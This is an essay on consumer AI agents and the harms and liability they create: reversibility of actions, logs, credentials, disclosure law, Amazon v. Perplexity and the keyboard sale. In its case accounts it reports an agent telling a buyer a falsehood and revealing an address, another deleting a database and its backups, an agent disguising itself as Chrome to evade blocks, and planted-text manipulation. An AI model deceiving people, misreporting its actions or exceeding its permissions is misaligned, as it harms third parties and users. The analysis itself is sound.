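AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much is at stake and whether they can be reversed. The agent takes minor reversible actions at once and offers an undo button, and it lists major reversible ones in a digest for the user to read later. A fixed rule governs minor irreversible actions, and only major irreversible ones go to a person for approval.

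This saves the user's attention for the cases where a mistake would last. The digest is the weak point, because many actions can be undone only for a while. If the agent orders a $900 sofa that the shop takes back within 14 days, the user has to read the digest within that time. An action may also be reversible for the user but not for the other person it affects.

| Action | What the user can recover | What may remain |
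|---|---|---|
| Buying something | The price, if the shop accepts the return | The time and trouble of sending it back |
| Deleting a file | The file, if there is a backup | Work lost since the last backup |
| Booking a viewing | Her free afternoon, if she cancels | Another applicant has lost the slot |
| Sending a false message | The recipient's correct understanding | Whatever the recipient did before the correction |
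| Disclosing an address | Nothing | The recipient knows where she lives |

Providers can make some actions easier to reverse. *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Link, the wallet Muse uses for payments, guarantees free returns. Deleting a file can mean moving it to a bin that empties after 30 days. But the agent must not have access to the backup copy. Lambert cites a founder who said in April that a programming agent had deleted his company's entire live database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider.

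If an agent sends a buyer the user's address, deleting the message won't make the buyer forget it. The same is true of a medical condition, a secret minimum price or the fact that a house will be empty in August. No later step can undo such a disclosure, so the provider has to prevent it. An agent should therefore need clearer permission to reveal a secret worth $20 than to spend $20.

Repair is also incomplete when somebody has relied on a wrong message. Suppose the agent wrongly confirms a viewing, and the landlord takes an afternoon off work to show the flat. He loses the afternoon unless a correction reaches him before he leaves work. The agent should tell the user about an error as soon as it finds one, and whoever corrects the message should tell the landlord plainly what was wrong. He may also deserve compensation for his time.

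An agent's attempt to repair a mistake also has consequences. Muse's quick apology to the keyboard buyer may have been kind, but Muse also offered another day without asking Robb, which risked a second failed pickup. In such a case, an agent could be allowed to send a short correction at once, such as "Please don't wait, the seller isn't here", and leave apologies and new promises to its user.

### Tracing an action afterwards

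Someone has to find out what happened before they can repair a mistake, so the activity log should show what triggered each action, what the agent read, decided and did, which permission it relied on, and what the reviewer decided. Software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent that gives its user a false account could put the same account in its own records.

A complete log contains much of the user's mail and a good deal about other people, so a leak could do more harm than most of the errors the log helps to trace. A provider can reduce this risk by storing references to emails instead of copies and by deleting old entries. But entries deleted after a week will be gone when a wrong charge appears on the monthly bank statement.

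The user's log also doesn't help the buyer, who may not know that he is dealing with an agent. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), propose shared technical systems for such cases. An agent identifier, a little like a number plate, would let an outsider see which agent he is dealing with and could link to further information, such as who runs it and where to complain. They also propose ways to tie an agent to a legally identifiable person or company, to report incidents and to undo an agent's actions.

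Identifying an agent doesn't show that it has permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with a scheme built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The scheme uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation credential links the two and states what the agent may do.

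In the flat hunt, the delegation credential could state that this agent may request viewings for this user until 31 December. When the agent contacts a letting agency, the agency's software checks the digital signature, which won't match if anyone has altered the terms. It then checks that the credential hasn't expired and that the user hasn't withdrawn it. If the agent tries to sign a lease, the software blocks it, because the credential covers only viewings. This protects the agency even if the agent's own safeguards have failed.

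The credential doesn't prove that what the agent says is true. Muse could have proved it was allowed to sell Robb's keyboard and still told the buyer that Robb was there. An agent manipulated by planted text would also have valid credentials, though it could use them only for the actions they cover. And if the agent shows every website the same identifier, the websites can combine their records and track the user. Using a separate identifier for each website would make this harder, but the provider would still need to be able to link them when someone makes a complaint.

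Identifiers would also make incident reports more useful. The man outside Robb's building could give Robb a bad rating, but he had no obvious way to report Muse. With an identifier in the chat, he could have sent the time and the message to Meta or an independent body, which could have compared them with the log and looked for similar cases. Near misses should be reported too, because if a reviewer keeps blocking attempts to send out addresses, the provider can correct the cause before one gets through. A bounty programme doesn't replace these reports, because it pays people who look for faults rather than those harmed by one.

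Outsiders currently have little evidence of how well these barriers work. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed. It found no published results from the developers' own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by anyone else for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, permissions and barriers. The index predates Muse, dots and Duet. Sheasha's account of Muse's design is more detailed than a buyer of most software could expect, but it does not include how often the barriers fail.

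## What is owed to the people and websites an agent deals with?

The safeguards in Muse and dots mostly protect the user. Third parties, such as a landlord who receives an agent's email or a friend whose messages it reads, can argue that they should know when they are dealing with software, be left alone by agents if they wish, and keep control of their own information and property. Users can reasonably resist some of these claims. For example, a shop that turns agents away may only want to stop people comparing prices.

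### Telling people that they are dealing with software

In May 2018, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of its new Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person, and the people who answered didn't seem to realise it was a machine. Critics called this deception, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. It was still hard to tell human callers from the machine. A year later, The New York Times reported that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls. Similarly, Meta's staff now make some of Muse's calls.

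Disclosure matters even when the other party benefits, as the salon did by gaining a customer. Someone who knows that she is talking to software can repeat the date, ask whether the customer has confirmed it and decide how much to say. The buyer in Toronto would have had reason to doubt "Yep I'm here!" if he had known that no person wrote it.

One reply is that people treat users worse when an agent discloses that it is a machine, and there is evidence for this. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself as a machine sold as much as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. A landlord might likewise ignore an email from an agent but answer one from a person.

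The same result supports disclosure, because it shows how much people care whether they are dealing with a chatbot. The objection to disclosure is stronger when the user depends on the agent, for example because a speech impairment makes phoning difficult. Relay services already pass on messages for deaf or speech-impaired callers, and US disability rules require businesses to treat these calls like any other. A similar rule could protect people who need an agent without letting the agent pose as a person.

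Disclosure matters less when the user has read and approved the message, since she then stands behind it. The law draws its lines elsewhere.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California | They must not mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message's content and so promote a sale or influence a vote. Clear disclosure avoids liability. |
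| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026 | The provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people | People must learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. |
| The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 and its regulations | Whoever makes the call | With some exceptions, a call to a mobile or home phone with an artificial voice needs prior consent. The message must state who is responsible for it. |

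California's law probably doesn't cover most messages from a user's own account. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. If the user writes most of her own email and her agent sends a few messages, the account doesn't fit that definition. The separate email address that OpenAI plans to give each dot is more likely to count as a bot. Even then, an honest request to view a flat doesn't deceive the landlord about the content of the message.

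The EU rule is broader because it doesn't depend on intent or on who owns the account. An agent that emails a landlord and handles his reply seems to interact with him directly, and he can't tell from the user's address that it is AI. If the agent only drafts the email and the user sends it, the user is interacting with him. The duty falls on the provider, so OpenAI should build the disclosure into dots for its European users. The Act can also apply to a provider outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it may apply when an American's Muse writes to a hotel in Rome. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving older systems more time to comply with another part of Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, but the proposal didn't change the date for this duty.

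US telephone rules, which don't cover email, require consent for some calls that use an artificial voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's readings of the statute behind these rules, though it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is anything else. The consent rule leaves out most business landlines, so an agent can usually phone a restaurant without consent. A plumber who answers on his mobile is covered, but he may have consented by advertising the number for bookings. The caller has to name whoever is responsible for the call. That doesn't include saying that the voice is artificial, though in August 2024 the FCC proposed a duty to disclose AI-generated calls.

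In the US, then, an agent can often write from its user's account without saying that it is an AI. Providers could still add a line such as "I'm an AI assistant writing for Anna Berg, who will read your answer". That way, the landlord would know who is responsible and that a person will see what he writes.

### A thousand polite questions

Suppose a small letting agency advertises a flat without mentioning pets, and 1,000 users' AI agents each email to ask whether the landlord allows a cat. At two minutes per reply, answering them all would take the agency more than 33 hours and cost about $667 at $20 an hour. If the users had to write their own emails, perhaps only 30 would bother, and the agency could answer them in an hour.

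A limit of three new contacts a day per agent wouldn't help, because each agent has sent only one courteous message. The users suffer too, because the agency may stop reading its email and miss the message from the person who would have taken the flat.

A provider can instead count the messages that all its users' agents send to one recipient. But if it allows 20 a day, the last user in the example waits 50 days for her answer. The provider would do better to ask once and share the reply. In 2018 Google proposed using Duplex this way, to phone a shop once about its holiday hours and publish them for everyone. The question about the cat would then take the agency two minutes, or 20 if ten providers each asked. Sharing doesn't work for questions whose answer depends on who is asking, such as whether a user can view the flat at three on Thursday.

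A website that receives too many requests can refuse them with a standard code, 429, and specify when the agent may try again. A receptionist has nothing comparable, but a business can set up a channel only for agents, where software can look up the pet policy and book an open viewing slot without taking up staff time. A small agency may not be able to build one, but a listing site could run one for thousands of agencies. Businesses might then neglect the phone, giving people without agents worse service.

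If the agency charged about 67 cents a question, enough to cover two minutes of work, many agents would probably read the advertisement more carefully before asking. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested a similar way to deter junk email in 1992, with senders spending computing time instead of money. Since July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has let some websites charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch. But a tenant who asked about 50 flats would pay $33.50, which matters most to those with the least money. An agency that earned money from questions would also have a reason to leave things out of its advertisements. A small deposit that the agency returns after any genuine enquiry would avoid most of these problems.

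A business that wants no automated enquiries should have to say so only once. The provider can record the refusal and apply it to every user's agent, and users can still write to the business themselves.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Large websites have gone further and tried to keep agents out altogether. The leading US case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on Amazon in the customer's own account. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, then changed course. Amazon sued on 4 November. It alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

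Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For a civil claim under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Land reported. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

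On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside because it concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's machine then makes the request to Amazon. The court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

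Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two earlier cases with different outcomes. In one, a company was liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. In the other, a browser extension did not create liability because it only collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but it doesn't connect its maker's servers to the website either. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. That evidence included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price.

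Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on 21 September that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by its own servers. By then, the case was back in the district court. The August ruling settled only the injunction and expressly left contract and tort claims open.

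It may also do little for Muse, which Amazon blocked from its store on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Cooley warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer run a greater legal risk, and Muse and dots browse from machines in a data centre. Sheasha describes Muse's machine as the user's "own dedicated computer in the cloud", so Meta could argue that the user is still the visitor. But the Assistant also worked at the user's direction, and it is harder to say that the user made the visit when a proactive agent notices a price drop and goes to the shop unasked.

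### Does an agent inherit its user's right to visit a site?

Perplexity argued in a November 2025 statement, reproduced in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, that software is becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent". By that reasoning, a customer who may send an employee to a shop may also send software. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement to take its orders. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that such services should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

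Neither comparison fits very well. A delivery app sells a restaurant's meals to the public, while Muse buys for one customer who already has an Amazon account. But an employee doesn't check the same shelf 48 times a day, and no employer sends millions of people to do so.

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials, though Meta maintains that the agent can't see passwords. Capturing credentials would be a good reason to block Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. This objection is weaker, because a customer who pays for what she buys has no duty to look at the shop's recommendations. Amazon's own AI shopping tool has also drawn complaints. In January 2026, CNBC reported that small retailers said it offered their products without asking them.

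A website's owner can fairly limit how often agents visit and require them to disclose who sent them, but has much less reason to refuse an agent that behaves well. The law doesn't make this distinction and leaves sites broad freedom to set terms. Collecting even public pages carries some legal risk. Ropes & Gray recall that hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won on the hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

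These terms can create a problem for users. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring claims against them. A user may not know which shops her agent has visited. The provider should therefore keep track of sites that refuse agents, and for those sites the agent should give her a link to follow herself.

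### How an agent can identify itself to a website

Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, as IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out. The simplest way to do this is with the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each page request to identify itself. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant. The string is also easy to fake, because any program can put "Chrome" in it. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors they accept, but programs can ignore it.

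A digital signature is much harder to fake. The provider holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. When the agent requests a page, the provider's software uses the secret key to sign details such as the site's address and the time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature, and a copied one fails at another site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The signature identifies the provider, so the site doesn't have to learn who the user is. A separate identifier for each agent would make complaints easier to trace.

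A site that can recognise agents can give them their own limits, but it can also block them or show them higher prices. If it does, agents that identify themselves do worse than disguised ones, which helps to explain why Perplexity wouldn't label its Assistant. Sites would get more cooperation if they promised access, within stated limits, to any agent that signs its requests. Disguise may not work for long anyway. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by its own account, Muse doesn't identify itself.

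### People who appear in the user's messages

Suppose the user's friend Ben writes that he can come to dinner on Friday, that he has separated from his wife and that he is off work with depression. The agent reads the email to find the date. It may also store the rest in case it is useful later. Ben hasn't agreed to any of this and may not know that his friend has an agent.

Sataua notes that agents work better the more they know about a user's friends, family and colleagues, so they tend to collect such details. If Ben has 200 contacts and one in ten lets an agent read their mail, 20 agents may hold notes about him. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that the 3.9 billion people on Meta's services could feed Muse's memory of other people, with no way to opt out. Meta says it keeps each user's data on a separate machine, so the 20 sets of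 notes needn't become a single profile of Ben. But he can't check this and has no settings to change.

An agent can pull out of Ben's email the fact that he is ill, keep it for years and use it when it plans something else. Ben chose to send the email, and mail companies have always stored such messages, but a friend usually knows what not to repeat, and an old email sits unused until somebody looks for it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

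The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activity, so a user can generally let an agent organise her dinner without taking on legal duties towards Ben. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, or a business owner who has the agent read customers' mail. The UK, where both Muse and dots are available, has very similar rules.

A company that decides why and how to use Ben's data needs a legal basis. It may rely on a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against Ben's interests. Information about his depression has stronger protection, and the company would normally need his explicit consent or another specific exception. If it got his data from someone else, it must also tell him within a month that it holds the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Providers will probably rely on that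 exception, since writing to everyone mentioned in every inbox would itself be intrusive.

Ben can also ask for a copy of his data, object to its use or demand its deletion. To comply, the provider would have to search other people's private mail for him, and that mail may mention more than one Ben. The US has no general federal privacy law. California gives people a right to have a business delete the data it collected from them, which may not include what an agent learned about Ben from a friend's inbox.

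Rights that Ben has to exercise himself help him little if he doesn't know about the agent. The agent would protect him better by using other people's information only for the task at hand and storing none of it without a clear need. It could note that Ben is coming on Friday, leave out his marriage and illness, and delete the note on Saturday.

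## Who is responsible when an agent acts wrongly?

If an agent tells a letting agency about Ben's illness, or keeps a landlord waiting for a tenant who never comes, the person harmed has to claim from a person or a company, usually the user or the provider. The agent itself has no money and can't appear in court. Its promises may bind the user under contract law. Whoever should have prevented the harm may have to pay for it under the law of negligence and defective products, but some losses fall outside both areas of law.

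### Why nobody can sue the software

In law, an agent is somebody who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US case law, which courts often follow, requires both to be persons. Companies qualify because they can own property, owe money and go to court, but a computer program does not qualify. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that the Restatement treats a program as an instrument that a person uses, much like a dog or a tool. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the UK. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in August when it called Perplexity's shopping Assistant a tool.

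Agency law controls human agents partly by threatening them. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a human agent who exceeds his authority may have to honour the deal himself, lose his pay or owe damages. If he hides that he is acting for somebody else, the other side can hold him to the contract too. These threats don't deter software, and a seller who unknowingly deals with an AI agent can't sue the agent as it could a human one. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well either when agents act very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions.

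Desai and Riedl put more faith in technical limits. They argue that an agent can't buy blueberries unless the shop's software accepts the order, so the shop can refuse orders it doesn't want. That works for a business with an ordering system, but it would not have helped the buyer in Toronto, who was reading ordinary messages from a private seller's account.

The Restatement says programs are instruments "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell argues that systems able to cope with unexpected situations should already count as persons, either directly or by controlling a limited liability company. But a company with no money can't compensate a landlord any better than software can, and the provider could blame it for the harm. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes a legal scholar's warning that legal personhood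 could let those who profit from AI escape the consequences.

The provider, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company was acting as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* takes this as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable. One could similarly argue that Meta is the agent of everyone who uses Muse and so owes them care and loyalty. The argument is weaker for consumer products because *Mobley* concerns employment law and hasn't settled whether Workday is liable, and because a provider can write in its terms that it does not agree to be anyone's agent.

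### When the agent's deal binds the user

Suppose a user tells her agent to sell her bicycle for at least $140, but the agent agrees to sell it for $90. Although the software isn't a legal agent, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply the categories of agency law to decide whether she must sell at that price.

*Actual authority* covers what the user has allowed, in words or by implication. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, when others charge $100 and $75. He probably has the authority to do so, because a reasonable person in his place could believe that the boss would agree. An AI agent's beliefs are harder to establish, so a court might have to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the user's instructions. The instructions in the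 bicycle sale need little interpretation, since the user set a minimum price and the agent ignored it.

That limit protects the user, but the buyer may still be able to hold her to the deal through *apparent authority*, which exists when her own words or conduct give him good reason to think that the agent may make it. A buyer who receives an offer from her account can't see her private minimum, so she may have to sell for $90 even though she never agreed to that price. A court may also treat her as having approved the sale, which is called *ratification*, if she learns about it and keeps the $90.

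Every US state except New York, which has its own law, has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no human knew about it. A user therefore can't cancel a sale just because she was asleep when her agent agreed to it. The rule mostly protects the other side, but it also protects her if a shop wants to back out of a deal with her agent.

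Her right to cancel because her agent made a mistake is more contested. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and the agent orders 101 two-packs. Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo an error if the other side's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. No contract can take this right away. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) concludes that customers can reverse their agents' errors regardless of the provider's terms, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also presents section 10 as a remedy for users.

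The wording of section 10 doesn't support them, because it covers only mistakes that a person makes herself while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 101 instead of 1 into a shop's order form. If a user gives a correct instruction and her own agent misreads it, she has made no error, and the agent isn't another person's. Under the official comments, this is a "system error", governed by the contract and the general law of mistake. The comments don't bind a court, but they are clear, so a user can't safely rely on section 10 to undo an order that her agent got wrong.

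Section 10 can even work against her. If a buyer accidentally offers her agent $1,500 instead of $150 and the agent accepts without asking him to confirm, he can cancel. Under the general law of mistake, he could usually cancel only if the other side had reason to know about his mistake or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a bicycle sale, that is most likely the seller. According to the guide, attributing an action to someone doesn't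 settle who finally bears the loss, so the seller may still have a claim against the provider.

An optional article 8 gives her some protection. The buyer can't rely on her agent's action if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't. If her agent offers the bicycle for $1.40, he should realise that something is wrong. If it offers the bicycle for $90, she probably has to sell, because that is a believable price for an old bicycle. UNCITRAL wrote these rules with trade in mind. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

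### The Air Canada chatbot

An agent's false statement can cost its user money even if the contract is sound. The best-known case so far involved a business and its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied the day before flying home. The airline refused because it didn't accept retroactive applications. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that ruled out requests after the trip.

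In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, a customer, a duty of care and had carelessly given false information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline had denied liability for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it described as "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

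The case is a weak precedent, although it is often quoted. A few days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) cautioned fellow lawyers in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada was also dealing with a customer on its own website, whereas a private person whose agent writes to a stranger may not owe the stranger the same duty of care. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never showed them to the tribunal, so the case doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have protected it.

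### Careless users and careless providers

Negligence doesn't depend on a contract. Broadly, somebody who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the foreseeable harm this causes to people she owes a duty of care. A user might be negligent if she knew that her agent had made false promises before and still let it arrange meetings alone. A provider might be negligent if it released an agent that gave out home addresses and a simple approval step would have prevented this. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise as the industry learns, so light supervision that seems reasonable today may look negligent in a few years.

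A claimant in the US can also argue that the product's design was defective. Courts would then probably consider whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI's read-only rule for unassigned research could make it harder for a competitor to argue that none was, because it shows that a provider can let an agent look for work without letting it act.

However, courts in the US and Canada are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss, with no injury or damaged property, unless the two sides had a special relationship. Moffatt won because he had such a relationship as a customer of the business he sued. A landlord who loses a week's rent because a stranger's AI agent booked a viewing and never cancelled might not have one, and so might not recover the money.

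Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to users as well as providers. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, nobody was known to have won with this defence, so the law was a precaution. Business groups feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence of how the AI had behaved.

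The final text lets defendants dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that somebody else was at fault. In California, Meta could not defend itself by saying that Muse acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what Muse would do. That argument is close to the forbidden one, because a language model's exact words are always hard to predict. But courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, and after the press coverage in September, Meta could hardly argue that it didn't foresee an agent giving a stranger its user's address.

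Few rulings directly address consumer agents. Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in mid-2026 that responsibility for their actions remained unsettled in the US, though regulators around the world were making clear that businesses can't avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. This stance helps people who interact with a company's agent more than those whose own agent has made a bad deal.

### The EU's new product rules

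The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers would help someone who has no access to the provider's logs.

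The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. An agent that deletes ten years of family photos could lead to a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, or a breach of privacy on its own. If an agent overpays for a flat, sells a bicycle too cheaply or sends its user's address to a stranger, the user gets nothing under the directive unless covered damage follows. Mistakes like these are among the most likely for an agent that writes, books and pays.

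Dots are already available in the European Economic Area, and products on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software is a product. But if an update substantially changes a product after the deadline, the new rules apply to the updated version. Products like these change often, so this may happen soon after the deadline.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, though an agent that looks for flats would rarely count as high-risk. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.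 Someone in the EU who loses money through an agent must therefore rely mainly on national law, which differs from country to country.

### What providers' terms take away

Even a user with a good claim may have given up most of it by accepting the provider's terms. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 limited the company's total liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Meta's general terms of January 2025 had a similar limit. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone with a free agent at most $100, even if the agent's mistake had cost her thousands.

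Proskauer found that makers of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility in their terms for what the products did and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. If a landlord sued the maker over a false promise, the user might have to pay the maker's costs as well as her own. Proskauer expects courts to look to these terms first when a user and a provider disagree about who should pay.

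Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is grossly unfair or that the user had no real chance to see. EU law also stops companies from using a contract to limit their liability under the Product Liability Directive. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a landlord who has never used Muse isn't subject to Meta's limit. The keyboard buyer in Toronto may be subject to it, because he was using Facebook Marketplace and had presumably accepted Meta's general terms.

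### The keyboard sale, claim by claim

The table below is an analysis, not a record of a real lawsuit, and it assumes the published accounts of the sale are correct. Ontario law would apply, and the province's Electronic Commerce Act has rules similar to sections 10 and 14 of UETA. The rows on UNCITRAL, California and the EU show what might have happened if their rules had applied instead.

| Claimant | Defendant | Rule | Likely result |
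|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robb | Contract made through an electronic agent; apparent authority | Robb probably has to sell at the agreed price or pay the extra cost of a similar keyboard |
| Robb, to cancel the sale | Buyer | Unexpected action (UNCITRAL, article 8) | Fails, because a low price for a used keyboard doesn't show that something is wrong |
| Buyer | Robb | Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Weak, because "Yep I'm here!" came after he had made the trip and cost him 11 minutes at most |
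| Robb | Meta | Negligence | Possible if Muse shared the address without permission, but he would have to prove a loss that the law recognises |
| Robb | Meta | Contract | Meta's terms probably limit any award to a small sum, unless consumer law overrides them |
| Buyer | Meta | Negligence, with California's AB 316 | Meta can't blame Muse's autonomy, but he still has to prove carelessness and a loss |
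| Robb or buyer | Meta | EU Product Liability Directive | Fails, because it doesn't cover a low price, a wasted evening or a disclosed address |
| Anyone | Muse | None | Impossible |

Nobody in this table would recover much. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal's fees were C$125, which could easily exceed the buyer's loss. If the man had attacked Robb, the same disclosure could have led to a large claim, though Meta would probably have blamed the attacker. Damages depend heavily on how much harm happens to follow, so a provider may pay nothing for a fault that puts thousands of people at risk.

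### Is there a responsibility gap?

Even if the law can always name somebody to pay, that person may not deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which dealt with machines that learn. Applied to the false message in Toronto, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
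2. A learning machine acts on rules that nobody wrote and that neither its maker nor its user can fully predict.
3. Neither Meta nor Robb, then, had enough control over the message "Yep I'm here!".
4. Muse can't be morally responsible either, because it is a machine.
5. So nobody is responsible for the message.

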